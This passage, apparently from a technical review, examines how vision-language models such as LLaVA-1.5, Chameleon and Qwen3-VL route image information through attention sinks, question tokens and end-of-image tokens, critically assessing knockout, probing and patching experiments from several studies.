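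Their second test is more direct. They prevented all tokens in the language model from attending to the image tokens, so each image token passed through the layers without receiving anything from the other image tokens. They then checked which words the model associated with each one after the last layer. Across 300 photographs of cats and 300 of people, the sinks were strongly associated with "cat" or "person". Other image tokens were associated with far fewer fitting words.

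Luo and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to predict properties of a photograph from the encoder's vectors. One used the average of the image's sinks, and another used the average of five randomly chosen ordinary tokens. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy with CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA-1.5.

| Property | Chance | Ordinary tokens | Encoder-born sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class of the object | 10.0% | 51.2% | 86.5% |
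| Brightness of the scene | 25.0% | 36.1% | 65.3% |
| Number of objects (1 to 4) | 25.0% | 44.7% | 55.5% |
| Quadrant that contains the object | 25.0% | 29.5% | 31.0% |

A linear classifier can recover a good deal from the sinks about what is in the picture, but almost nothing about where it is. The comparison with five random patches somewhat favours the sinks, because five patches out of 576 may all miss the object. An average over every patch would have been a stronger baseline. Even without the comparison, 86.5 per cent is far above chance for so few tokens.

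It's less clear what the language model can do with such a summary. When LLaVA-1.5-7B received only the sinks, its score fell from 133 to 55 on questions about position and from 160 to 60 on counting. A version with a separate connecting network for sinks scored 28.9 on geometry problems with the sinks alone, 21.8 with the other tokens alone, and 23.4 with both.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the sinks help with questions about the whole image and can hurt performance on questions about local detail. The losses on position and counting fit the classifier results. The gain on geometry is harder to explain, because geometry problems often depend on exact labels and lengths in a diagram. The summary may help, or the model may guess better when it receives less visual input. Testing the model without an image could separate these explanations.

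### Moving the sinks and projecting them separately

Under the language model's causal mask, only later patches can attend to a sink in the middle of the image and use its summary. Luo and colleagues therefore moved the sinks that formed in the encoder to the front of the image tokens, where all the others could attend to them, without any training. On 1,000 mathematical questions about images, InternVL2.5-4B and Phi-3.5-Vision each answered four more correctly, DeepSeek-VL-7B five more and Molmo-7B eighteen more. The first three gains are too small to mean much. On TextVQA, which tests reading text in images, three of the four models did slightly worse.

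They also trained models with two connecting networks, one for sinks and one for all other image tokens, on the theory that a single network can't handle such different vectors well. A 3-billion-parameter model's score on MME, a broad test of perception and reasoning, rose from 1,455 to 1,679.

However, this version also had the sinks at the front. With two networks and the sinks at the end, the score was only 1,318, and the model was worse than the original on four of six benchmarks. A smaller model with the sinks at the end improved on five of six, mostly by very little. Separate projection may help, but in the larger model the improvement depended on the position of the sinks. Luo and colleagues then let the model use the sinks more for some questions than for others. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, this changed most scores by less than a point.

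### When do sinks help?

Choi and colleagues studied both kinds of sink in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They found an average of 2.6 sinks per image from the vision encoder and about seven from the language model. The language model's sinks appear in layer 2 and remain until the last layer.

They trained linear classifiers on the vectors in each layer, using computer-generated scenes of simple objects. The classifiers predicted the number, size, colour and shape of the objects better from either kind of sink than from five random ordinary tokens, especially in early and middle layers. The advantage was largest for the number of objects. This is surprising for the sinks from the language model, which Kang and colleagues found contribute little. But a classifier can only show that a vector contains information, not that attention passes it on.

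Choi and colleagues tested whether the model uses the information by changing the keys in one layer at a time. They multiplied the keys of encoder-born sinks by a factor *g* and those of all other image tokens by 1 − *g*, trying eleven values of *g* from 0 to 1. On MMStar, a test with several kinds of question, the best setting raised accuracy by up to 6.5 points on fine-grained perception and 7.1 on logical reasoning. Accuracy on coarse perception fell in every group of layers, even at the best setting. They infer that sinks help with some tasks and hurt others, and that the effect also depends on the layer.

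These results are hard to attribute to more or less attention to sinks. The reported gains use the best of eleven settings for each task, chosen on the test questions themselves, so some of the gain is luck. Shrinking a key also moves its attention score towards zero, which reduces attention only if the score was positive. If a token's score is −2, halving its key raises the score to −1 and makes its weight 2.7 times as large relative to tokens whose scores haven't changed. And because the two factors sum to 1, every setting changes at least some of the image keys, which may have hurt coarse perception regardless of the balance between sinks and other tokens.

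Choi and colleagues avoided the first problem by training a small network to set the factors for each input. The network took the vector at the last prompt position as input, and the rest of the model stayed fixed. In layer 10, the best single layer, this raised the score on MMStar by 0.7 points and on CVBench, a test of counting and spatial judgement, by 2.1. The sinks always got the smaller factor, which settled near 0.05 for counting questions and between 0.30 and 0.45 for the MMStar tasks. The network therefore reduced the sinks' keys most for counting questions, even though classifiers could predict the number of objects from the sinks especially well.

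These experiments provide little evidence about when sinks from the language model help, because giving those sinks their own factor improved the best settings by only 0.2 points on average.

### Sink, dead and alive tokens

In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) reach a very different conclusion about the same model, LLaVA-1.5. They took its image tokens for 10,000 photographs, just before the language model processes them, grouped them by similarity and compared the groups across images. They report that about 40 per cent of the tokens are nearly the same for every image. These are either sinks or what they call dead tokens, which attract little attention. The other 60 per cent, the "alive" tokens, are closer to the language model's word vectors and carry the meaning specific to the image.

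The sinks that formed in the encoder were especially similar across images. Fan and colleagues averaged them within each of 1,000 images, and the averages had a cosine similarity above 0.99 between images. Their nearest entry in the model's vocabulary was the fragment "igh", which doesn't describe anything in an image.

They then removed each group before the language model started. The scores are averages over several benchmarks:

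| Tokens removed | All tests | General questions | Locating objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 58.7 | 54.0 |
| Encoder-born sinks | 52.8 | 58.7 | 53.8 |
| All sinks | 52.8 | 58.6 | 54.1 |
| Dead tokens | 53.7 | 58.7 | 57.7 |
| As many alive tokens, at random | 50.1 | 57.2 | 48.5 |

There is strong evidence that some image tokens are dead. These make up about 30 per cent of the image tokens, and removing them improved the model's ability to locate objects, while removing the same number of alive tokens made it clearly worse. The evidence that sinks don't hold a summary of the image is weaker. Pruning shows that the model can do without the sinks in these tests, but they may still hold information that other image tokens duplicate.

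### Do the studies contradict each other?

They partly talk past each other, because they select different tokens:

| Study | What counts as a sink | Sinks per image |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, encoder-born | Vector length of at least 100 in the encoder | 3 to 5 of 576 |
| Choi and colleagues, encoder-born | Entry of at least 60 in one encoder dimension | 2.6 of 576 |
| Choi and colleagues, from the language model | Entry of at least 20 in one language-model dimension | About 7 of 576 |
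| Fan and colleagues, both kinds | Groups of similar tokens that include those with long vectors or massive activations | About 58 of 576 |
| Zhang and colleagues, ten newer models | At least 100 times uniform attention, outside the object's box | Up to 5 of several thousand in most models |

The figure of 58 comes from subtracting the 30 per cent of tokens that are dead from the total of 40 per cent. It is roughly six times the number that Choi and colleagues found for both kinds together. Fan and colleagues removed whole groups of similar tokens, which may explain part of the difference. Their percentages are also approximate.

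Zhang and colleagues would probably not count an encoder-born sink in LLaVA-1.5 as a sink, because it receives only 1.13 per cent of the attention on the image, or 6.5 times an even share. Their tests also provide little evidence about whether sinks hold summaries. When they kept only a quarter of Qwen3-VL-8B's image tokens from layer 20 on, its answers were the same whether or not those tokens included the sinks. But the questions were about small objects in large photographs, and a summary of the scene would be little help in answering them.

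The high similarity between sink vectors from different images is also compatible with the classifier results. Suppose each sink's vector is the sum of a part of length 10 that is the same for all images and a part of length 1 that is specific to the image. If the shared part and the image-specific parts are all at right angles to one another, two sinks from different images have a cosine similarity of 100/101, or about 0.99. A linear classifier can ignore the shared part and predict the object from the image-specific part.

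This could also explain why Fan and colleagues found "igh" where Luo and colleagues found "cat". Fan and colleagues compared the sink's vector with the vocabulary before the language model had processed the vector, when the common part would dominate. Luo and colleagues first passed the vector through all the layers, which could have amplified the specific part. To test whether the model uses that specific part, one could replace each encoder-born sink with its average over many other images, as suggested earlier for Gemma-4's sinks.

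Fan and colleagues say that LLaVA-1.5's language model largely disregards encoder-born sinks, whereas Luo and colleagues, and Choi and colleagues, measured far more attention to them than to ordinary tokens. Fan and colleagues identified these sinks by their length in the encoder's last layer, but LLaVA-1.5 takes its image tokens from the second-to-last. Luo and colleagues found that sinks stand out less in the last layer, so they and Fan's group may have selected different tokens.

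The 40 per cent figure doesn't apply to newer models. Fan and colleagues found no such repetitive groups in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL, whose image tokens were much more varied. Sinks that form in the encoder may be more widespread, since Luo and colleagues found them with three families of encoder. The signal was weaker in InternVL2.5-4B, which uses the encoder's last layer.

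## Which tokens have been shown to collect image information and pass it on?

Heavy attention can't identify an anchor token, because sinks attract it too. To call a token an anchor is to make four claims about it:

1. It can receive the information. Under a causal mask, it must come after the patches in question.
2. It encodes the information. Its vector must differ between images in a way that reveals their content, for instance so that a classifier can tell a cat from a dog.
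3. Later tokens read it. If they can no longer attend to it, the answer should get worse, unless another token holds the same information.
4. Changing its content changes the answer to match. If a vector from a dog photograph replaces the one from a cat photograph, the answer should move from "cat" towards "dog".

The fourth claim is the hardest to satisfy by accident. Almost any disturbance can make a model's answer worse, but disturbance alone would not be expected to produce the specific answer "dog".

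### Question tokens

Kaduri and colleagues made the best-known case that question tokens are anchors. They asked InternVL2-76B, an 80-layer model, to describe about 80 everyday photographs from the COCO collection. The question tokens made up less than 5 per cent of the sequence but received over 60 per cent of the attention while the model wrote its descriptions.

Some of that attention may go to sinks. Kaduri and colleagues divide the attention among image, question and generated tokens, with no separate group for the first token or the rest of the prompt template. The question group apparently includes other parts of the prompt, because keeping it in another of their experiments added 60 tokens to the context, far more than "describe the image" needs. If the group also includes the first token, much of the 60 per cent could have nothing to do with the image.

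The knockout experiments are more informative. In one condition, generated tokens could not attend to the image in any layer, so image information could reach the description only through the text tokens that follow the image. In the other, generated tokens could attend to the image, but question tokens could not attend to it.

To score the results, GPT-4 listed the physical objects in the original description and in the one written under knockout, ignoring colours and positions. Precision *P* is the share of objects in the new description that also appear in the original, and recall *R* is the share of the original's objects that survive. The F1 score combines them:

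$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In one example, LLaVA-1.5 originally described a cat in a bathroom sink, next to a toilet and some bottles. With generated tokens cut off from the image, it described a cat on a chair. Only the cat appeared in both descriptions, matching one of the two new objects to one of the original four, which gives an F1 of 0.33. Human raters agreed with GPT-4's object lists 96 per cent of the time. But the score measures agreement with the model's own earlier description, so it doesn't penalise mistakes that both descriptions share.

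Descriptions scored about 0.8 with no attention blocked. The score fell to 0.4 when generated tokens could not attend to the image, and to 0 when question tokens could not. LLaVA-1.5-7B showed the same pattern.

The score of 0.4 is good evidence that the question tokens, or template tokens near them, encode image information and pass it on. Guessing is unlikely to explain this score, because the model could also have guessed in the condition that scored 0.

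To see what this route leaves out, Kaduri and colleagues collected objects that disappeared from the descriptions when generated tokens could not attend to the image, and kept 231 that they could outline reliably. The model therefore needed direct access to the image to mention these objects. When this attention was not blocked, attention from the words naming an object peaked on it or right next to it for 73 per cent of the objects in the middle layers (30 to 40), compared with 10 per cent in the first ten layers.

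### What the score of zero shows

Direct reading of the image by generated tokens seems to depend on question tokens that have had access to the image. If the two routes were independent, with question tokens supplying half of the description and direct reading the other half, blocking the question tokens should have left the half that came directly. Nothing was left, although generated tokens could still attend to every patch. The 0 therefore doesn't prove that all image information passes through the question tokens.

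There are at least two possible explanations for this. The question tokens may pass on information about which image content is relevant, and without it the generated tokens produce queries that no longer match the relevant patches. Or the knockout may put the model in a state it never encountered in training, where the question tokens' representations resemble those from a prompt without an image, so the model writes as if there were no image.

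The examples from LLaVA-1.5 fit either explanation. The model still wrote fluent text, so it had not broken down altogether, but it described a photograph of pigeons as a person wearing a tie. For the photograph of a cat in a sink, it described a cat on a table. It may have guessed the cat correctly by luck, or it may still have read some information directly from the image.

The 0 therefore shows that the question tokens need access to the image for the model to produce a normal description, but not how much of the description those tokens hold. To test that, one could leave all attention intact and replace the question tokens' vectors with those from a run on a different photograph.

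### How much do the question tokens hold?

A second experiment gives a rough answer. Kaduri and colleagues had InternVL2 process an image with a request to describe it. They then discarded most of the stored image tokens and asked new yes/no questions from MME, the perception test mentioned earlier. MME has two questions per image, so guessing gets both right a quarter of the time.

| What the model kept | Tokens | Accuracy | Both questions right |
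|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,695 | 84.8% | 70.6% |
| Question tokens and top 5% of image tokens | 201 | 81.5% | 64.5% |
| Question tokens and top 2% of image tokens | 151 | 77.2% | 55.9% |
| A written description, given to a language model | 172 | 73.2% | 56.1% |
| Top 2% of image tokens only | 91 | 62.4% | 31.8% |
| Question tokens only | 60 | 61.0% | 28.5% |
| Guessing | – | 50% | 25% |

The second row is the compressed context, which the paper describes as 20 times smaller with 96 per cent of the performance. The 96 per cent is right for plain accuracy, but it overstates how much performance is kept because guessing already gets 50 per cent. Of the 34.8 points above guessing, the compressed context keeps 31.5, or about 90 per cent. The reported reduction in size varies. The project page gives a factor of 12, the supplement gives both a factor of 12 and "6% of all tokens" (a factor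 of about 17), and the counts in the table give a factor of 8.4.

The last row before guessing, where the model had only the question tokens, matters most for the anchor hypothesis. The model scored 11 points above guessing. Its accuracy was 70 to 74 per cent on scenes, artworks, film posters and celebrities, but 47 to 57 per cent on the presence, number, position and colour of objects. This suggests that the question tokens hold a rough summary of the image, though a poorer one than the F1 of 0.4 might imply, since the model could hardly tell which objects were present. However, the two tests differ. The MME questions came after the request for a description, so the stored question tokens had collected image information before the model received the questions it had to answer.

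Adding the question tokens to the top 2 per cent of image tokens raised accuracy from 62 to 77 per cent, which was also much higher than with the question tokens alone. The summary in the question tokens may help the model interpret the few remaining image tokens, which would fit the idea that reading image tokens directly depends on the question tokens.

### Replacing the content of text tokens

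In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) replaced the content of text tokens, and their results are evidence against anchors among those tokens. They used pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. At one layer per model, they copied in the vectors from a run on a picture of a yellow banana and checked whether the answer changed from "blue" to "yellow".

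Across nine models, copying the vectors at all positions changed 60 to 84 per cent of the answers. Copying only those at the image tokens changed 51 to 84 per cent, and copying only those at the text tokens changed 0 to 2 per cent. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the text tokens have no causal effect.

That claim is too strong for two of the models. In Qwen2-VL-7B, copying everything changed 82 per cent of the answers, while copying only the image tokens changed 57 per cent. Copying only the text tokens had no effect, but copying them along with the image tokens added 25 percentage points. In InternVL2-8B, they added 12 points. This would be expected if both sets of tokens held the colour, because changing only one set to "yellow" would leave "blue" for later layers to read in the image tokens or in some of the text tokens.

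In LLaVA-1.5-7B, patching the image tokens alone had almost the full effect (77 of 78 per cent), so the text tokens held hardly any of the decisive information at the patched layer. They could still have collected it later, because patching a single layer can't show what happens after it. That layer was tied to the point where the answer that fits the image overtakes the habitual one. The colour of one object is also the kind of detail that, according to Kaduri and colleagues, the model reads directly.

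### The end-of-image token

The clearest case of an anchor comes from a less common type of model, which learns from images and text together from the start and can generate both. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) compared two such models, Chameleon and Emu3, with four built on existing language models, including LLaVA-OneVision and Pixtral. All six place a special end-of-image token between the image and the text. This token comes after all the image patches, so it can receive information from the whole image.

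Serra and colleagues first measured how the text tokens distributed their attention across the image part of the prompt. In Chameleon-7B, the end-of-image token received 40 to 50 per cent of this attention in layers 2 to 6 and at least 15 to 20 per cent in the second half of the network. In Emu3, it received more than 30 to 40 per cent after layer 10. But Chameleon's last image token received 66 to 86 per cent in the middle and final layers, and in Emu3 a few tokens that specify the image's size received up to 40 per cent.

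To test which of these tokens encode the image's content, Serra and colleagues used 10,000 photographs of 100 kinds of animal. For each photograph, they took a token's vector, found the 30 photographs with the most similar vectors at that position, and calculated what percentage showed the same kind of animal. About 1 per cent would match by chance. The end-of-image token reached over 40 per cent in Chameleon-7B and over 25 per cent in Emu3. Chameleon's last image token and Emu3's size tokens stayed near zero, although they received a lot of attention. In LLaVA-OneVision, by contrast, ordinary image tokens were above 40 per cent, and the end-of-image token fell from about 20 per cent to below 10.

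Next they blocked text tokens from attending either to the end-of-image token or to all the image tokens before it. The table shows scores for questions about photographs (VQAv2) and for captions (COCO).

| Model | Task | Nothing blocked | End-of-image token blocked | Image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | Questions | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Chameleon-7B | Captions | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
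| Emu3 | Questions | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Emu3 | Captions | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Captions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Pixtral-12B | Questions | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Pixtral-12B | Captions | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.01 |

In Chameleon, blocking attention to the end-of-image token did more harm than blocking attention to all the image tokens. When the model could get image information only from the end-of-image token, it kept more than half of its captioning score. The evidence is weaker for Emu3. Serra and colleagues say that the end-of-image token matters more than the image tokens in both models, but Emu3's question-answering performance fell more when it could not attend to the image tokens. Emu3 evidently gets much of its image information directly from them.

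LLaVA-OneVision scored 0.00 on questions under knockout. A model without access to the image should still guess some answers correctly, especially yes/no answers, and Pixtral scored 0.37 under the same block. LLaVA-OneVision therefore no longer gave usable answers, which means the knockout did more than remove the image. The same may be true, to a lesser degree, of the 0 in Kaduri and colleagues' experiment.

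Chameleon's last image token also shows why a drop in performance after blocking a token isn't enough to establish that the token passes on image information. This token encodes almost nothing about the animal, but blocking it lowered the captioning score from 0.48 to 0.32. Serra and colleagues treat it as unimportant. The drop is too large to ignore, but it might come from the disturbance caused by removing any heavily attended token. In Janus, another model built on an existing language model, the end-of-image token encodes the kind of animal well, yet blocking it changed none of the scores by more than 0.01, so the model doesn't need to read the information from that token.

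Serra and colleagues then paired up 20 kinds of animal, such as flamingo and great grey owl, and copied the end-of-image token's vector at one layer from a run on a photograph of one animal into a run on a photograph of the other. The prompt ended with "This animal is a". From about a third of the way through the network, the copied vector made the animal it came from more probable than the one in the photograph in about 90 per cent of cases in Chameleon and 75 per cent in Emu3. The overlap between the resulting probabilities and those for the photograph that supplied the vector, where 1 means identical, peaked at 0.86 in Chameleon and 0.70 in Emu3. The same replacement had no measurable effect in LLaVA-OneVision.

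The end-of-image token in Chameleon therefore meets all four conditions, at least for the main object in a picture. The patching results don't show that the token also holds positions, counts or small text, because naming an animal requires none of these.

This dependence comes from training and isn't forced by the architecture. Serra and colleagues fine-tuned Chameleon-7B and Emu3 on 15,000 examples while hiding the end-of-image token from the text. Afterwards, blocking the token did little harm, and performance with all tokens visible stayed about the same. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data left the dependence in place. Serra and colleagues suggest three causes: training from scratch, generating images as well as text, and an image encoder that captures local appearance more than meaning. Generating images can't be sufficient, because Janus and VILA-U also generate images but don't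 depend on the token. The other two causes are hard to separate, since Chameleon and Emu3 share both.

In LLaVA-OneVision and Pixtral, Serra and colleagues blocked question tokens and generated tokens together. Their experiment therefore shows that text draws on many image tokens, but not which text tokens collect the information, so the results don't contradict the case for question tokens.

### Markers, instructions and content words

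There is much less evidence that other template tokens collect image information and pass it on. Pixtral has a marker at the end of each row of patches. When Serra and colleagues blocked the text from attending to these markers, the captioning score fell from 0.68 to 0.61 and the question-answering score from 0.79 to 0.76. The markers may hold a little image information, but such small losses could also occur because blocking attention disrupts the model.

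*Enhancing Multi-Image Understanding through Delimiter Token Scaling* (2026) reports a larger effect for the markers around each image in prompts with several images. Accuracy fell from 59.9 to 53.5 per cent when the markers were removed, and to 53.9 per cent when they were replaced with a different special token. The markers evidently help the model keep the images apart. The results don't show that the markers store image content, and the opening marker can't contain anything about its image because it comes before it.

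Whether an ordinary word collects image information and passes it on seems to depend on whether the word relates to the picture. In *From Vision to Language*, Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B short videos, each with two descriptions that differed in one detail, such as whether a girl was upset because of a cockroach or a loud noise. The prompt was the instruction "Choose the correct description" followed by the two options. They then prevented different parts of the text from attending to the video.

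Blocking the instruction cost at most 0.8 points of accuracy on descriptions of places and causes. Blocking a single option cost between 2.6 and 8.8 points. Blocking the whole prompt text cost 11 to 16 points, which left both models within about four points of their accuracy without any video. When only the answer tokens could not attend to the video, accuracy changed by less than 1.5 points. So nearly all the benefit of the video reached the answer through the prompt text, and mostly through the options. (A third set of descriptions, about the order of events, says little because both models did worse than guessing even with the video.)

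Testa and colleagues also blocked nouns, verbs and prepositions within the options separately. Blocking nouns, which they call "semantic anchors", had one of the largest effects, but it lowered the probability of both the correct and the incorrect description. This suggests that nouns take in visual information, but not that the model uses this information to choose between the options. In LLaVA-OneVision, the largest drops often came from blocking the words that distinguished the two descriptions, which is better evidence that those words affect the choice.

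In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested the question tokens separately from the template tokens that open the model's reply. They blocked each group from attending to the image from a given layer onwards. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, blocking the question tokens lowered accuracy on counting coloured shapes if the block started before about layer 44. Blocking the template tokens or the answer tokens made no difference when the model answered immediately. The template tokens therefore don't need to attend to the image directly, although they may still pass on what the question tokens have collected.

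### Words the model has already written

Generated words can also become anchors when the model reasons in writing before it answers. Osaka and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B how many objects of a certain colour were in one quarter of a synthetic picture. At different points in its reasoning, they replaced the stored keys and values of the image tokens with those from a picture with a different count. The swap moved the model's answers towards the other picture's count when it was made before the model had written down any of the relevant colours, but they observed no such shift once the model had written enough of them to determine the count.

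The model was apparently using the stored text instead of the image. But as Osaka and colleagues point out, it might also have settled on an answer by then, and that, rather than the written colours, would explain why it no longer needed the image.

Text tokens may also hold image information that their words don't express. Osaka and colleagues took the first 64 tokens of a written answer and had the model process them twice, once with the question tokens able to attend to the image and once without. They then cut off the image for everything written afterwards. When the text came from a run in which the question tokens could attend to the image, accuracy was 81 per cent if the question tokens could attend to it again and 66 per cent if they couldn't. Part of this gap existed before the cut (87 against 80 per cent), but the cut lowered accuracy by 6 points in the first case and 14 in the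 second. The words were identical, so the smaller drop must come from the model's internal vectors for those words or for the question, though the experiment can't show which.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seen, Said, or Forgotten?*, examined the same issue over conversations of several turns. They made the image tokens, the model's earlier replies, or both unreadable, and measured the loss *L*, which is higher when the model finds the correct next answer less likely. With *V* for the image and *A* for the earlier replies, they computed

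$$I=L(-V,-A)-L(-V)-L(-A)+L(\text{full})$$

Suppose the loss is 1.0 with everything available, 1.1 without the image, 1.1 without the replies and 2.0 without both. Then *I* is 0.8. Removing only one source raises the loss by just 0.1 because the other can replace it. A positive *I* indicates this redundancy.

A positive value doesn't show which facts the replies contain, so they also compared facts the model had stated with facts it had not. Earlier replies could replace the image for stated facts, but not reliably for unstated ones. In their example, a picture shows a red mug and a clock, and the first question asks what is on the table. If the reply mentions only the mug and the system then deletes the image tokens for the clock, the model may have no anchor to use when it is later asked the time.

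## Does the answer read the image directly or through the question?

Image information can reach a one-word answer by two main routes. On the direct route, the last token of the prompt, which produces the answer, attends to the image tokens. On the text-mediated route, the question tokens attend to the image tokens, and the last token then attends to the question tokens. Two studies of LLaVA-1.5 used attention knockout to test which route the model uses and reached different conclusions.

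### Two knockout studies

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, found signs that the answer draws on the image directly. They asked LLaVA-1.5 questions such as "What is on the bed?" about 100 photographs, and began the model's reply with "It is a" so that the next word had to name the object. When they stopped the last token from attending to the patches showing the object and those right next to them, the model kept 67 per cent of its performance. Blocking this attention only in layers 15 to 24 left 82 per cent, and blocking it only in the first ten layers had no effect. They infer that the last token takes information about the object from the image tokens in the middle and late layers.

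Another of their experiments suggests that much of the information reaches the last token indirectly. When they replaced the same patches with an average image token before the language model started, 87 per cent of the correct answers became wrong. Blocking the last token's attention to these patches made only 33 per cent wrong. So in roughly half of the cases the model needed the object's patches, but the last token did not need to read them. The information could have passed through the question tokens or through other image tokens, which the last token could still attend to. Neo and colleagues did not test the question tokens' role by blocking those tokens' attention to the image.

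Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, concluded that image information reaches the answer through the question tokens. They tested the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, which has 40 layers, on questions it had answered correctly, drawn from six GQA categories. They blocked attention in nine neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much the probability of the original answer fell.

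Stopping the last token from attending to the image made almost no difference to the answer's probability, apart from a slight drop for questions such as "In which part of the image is the dog?" Stopping it from attending to the question lowered the probability by up to about 30 per cent for one kind of question, mainly in the middle layers. Stopping the question tokens from attending to the image had the largest effect. It lowered the probability by about 60 per cent on average in the first few layers and, for four of the six kinds of question, by about 21 per cent around layer 10.

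Zhang and colleagues then blocked the patches showing the objects in the question separately from the rest of the image. Blocking the rest of the image accounted for most of the early drop, and blocking the objects' patches accounted for most of the later one. They conclude that the question tokens first receive general information about the image, then the details relevant to the question, before the result reaches the last token.

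The studies conflict less than they seem to, because their methods differ. Neo's group asked the model to name an object without hints, while three of Zhang's six kinds of question offered two possible answers, as in "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?" In Zhang's tests, the last token could also still read the image in the other 31 layers. In Neo's data, blocking ten layers did about half as much damage as blocking all of them, so blocking only a few layers can make a route look less important than it is.

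### When the information moves

Yin, Si and Wang, in *Lifting the Veil on Visual Information Flow in MLLMs*, also found that information moves from image to question in early layers. They multiplied attention weights by gradients to estimate which connections in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 mattered most. In layers 1 to 3, the connections from image tokens to the user's instruction mattered more than those among the image tokens. In layers 8 to 16, the connections among the image tokens mattered more. Stopping the instruction tokens from attending to the image in the first five layers changed the model's predictions markedly, but doing so in the last five had little effect.

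Yin and colleagues take this to mean that the image tokens pass most of their information to the instruction early, then pool what remains among themselves. To test the later stage, they blocked each kind of attention separately in the 13-billion-parameter model, two layers at a time. In deeper layers, blocking attention among the image tokens changed the predictions more than blocking the instruction's attention to the image did. The comparison is rough, because the 576 image tokens have far more connections with each other than with the instruction. But if disturbing the image tokens in deeper layers affects the answer, some later token must still be attending to them. The experiment doesn't show whether that is an instruction token or the last token.

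In *How Vision Becomes Language*, Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) estimated how much information about the correct answer is in the image tokens and the question tokens of two LLaVA models. They averaged each group's vectors in every layer, then estimated what share of the information was only in the question tokens, only in the image tokens, in both, or only in their combination. At the last layer, about 82 per cent was only in the question tokens and about 6 per cent only in the image tokens. When Wu and colleagues stopped the question tokens from attending to the image, more information remained only in the image tokens.

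We would expect this if the question tokens collect image information, but the 82 per cent also includes what the question itself reveals. "Wood or metal?", for example, narrows the answer to two words without the image. The method also compares the information available in two places, but doesn't measure which of them the last token reads.

*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that when LLaVA models must say where an object is, they need access to the object's patches mainly in the early and middle layers. The experiment cut off all tokens after the image from those patches at once, so it shows in which layers the information leaves the image tokens, but not whether it reaches the answer directly or through the question.

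### Swapping the content instead of blocking it

Salazar and colleagues tried to resolve the conflict with causal patching, which leaves all the attention connections in place. They paired images for which the same question had different answers, then copied vectors from one run into the other at either the image tokens, the question tokens or the last token.

Salazar's group used three tasks: naming an object (recognition), saying where one object is relative to another (spatial relations), and saying where a single object is in the picture (localisation). Each task had a synthetic version with coloured shapes on a white background and a natural version with mostly everyday photographs. They paired each image of shapes with one that differed only in the relevant feature, for example a star instead of a circle. They paired each photograph with its mirror image or, for recognition, with a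 photograph of a different object. The recognition photographs and questions came from Neo and colleagues. Salazar's group kept only pairs for which the model answered both questions correctly.

They measured the effect of a patch with a restoration score. Let *ỹ* be the correct answer for the other image:

$$\text{restoration score}=\frac{P(\tilde y\mid\text{patched run})-P(\tilde y\mid\text{original run})}{P(\tilde y\mid\text{other run})-P(\tilde y\mid\text{original run})}$$

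Suppose the original image shows a circle and the other a star. The model gives "star" a probability of 0.02 for the original image and 0.92 for the other. If copying the image tokens' vectors from the star run into the circle run raises the probability to 0.74, the score is

$$\frac{0.74-0.02}{0.92-0.02}=0.80$$

so the patch produced 80 per cent of the change that swapping the whole image would have produced. If copying the question tokens' vectors leaves the probability at 0.02, their score is 0. The researchers set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

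### The route depends on the task

In one experiment, Salazar and colleagues replaced the question tokens' vectors in all layers of Qwen3-VL-4B at once. The last token could then attend to image tokens from one picture and question tokens whose vectors had been computed with another. The table shows which picture the answer followed.

| Task | Images | Pairs | Followed the image tokens | Followed the question tokens |
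|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Synthetic | 200 | 100% | 0% |
| Recognition | Natural | 61 | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| Spatial relations | Synthetic | 200 | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| Spatial relations | Natural | 959 | 8.6% | 91.4% |
| Localisation | Synthetic | 200 | 100% | 0% |
| Localisation | Natural | 1,770 | 10.1% | 89.9% |

Recognition used the direct route, while spatial relations used the text-mediated route. Localisation was direct for a single shape on a white background but mostly text-mediated for photographs. Salazar's group suggest that because a photograph contains several objects, the model may first have to work out which one the question means, but they did not test this.

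Patching one layer at a time gave the same result and showed in which layers the information moved. For spatial relations, copying the image tokens' vectors changed the answer when done in early layers but not in later ones. By then, the information had moved to the question tokens, and in still later layers it moved to the last token. For recognition, copying the question tokens' vectors had no effect in any layer. This fits Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' experiment with blue and yellow bananas, in which patching the text tokens alone hardly ever changed the colour the model named.

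These results were similar in Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-4B, though Qwen3-VL-8B followed the question tokens in only 79.5 per cent of the synthetic spatial relations. LLaVA-1.5-7B differed in that localisation was at least partly text-mediated even for shapes.

Listing the possible answers in the prompt also changed the route for recognition. When Qwen3-VL-4B had to name a shape in a single word, copying the question tokens' vectors had no effect. When the prompt ended with "Answer only with" and a list of shapes, the same copying in the middle layers often changed the answer. Accuracy was at or near 100 per cent with both prompts, so difficulty doesn't explain the change in route. Rewording the question without listing answers didn't change the route.

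A likely reason is that a word such as "star" in the prompt gives the model a place to record whether the image contains a star. In Testa and colleagues' study of video descriptions, the answer options also took in most of the visual information. This helps reconcile the two knockout studies. Neo's group asked open recognition questions, which one would expect the model to answer by reading the image directly, while half of Zhang's question types listed the possible answers.

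### What the patching results leave open

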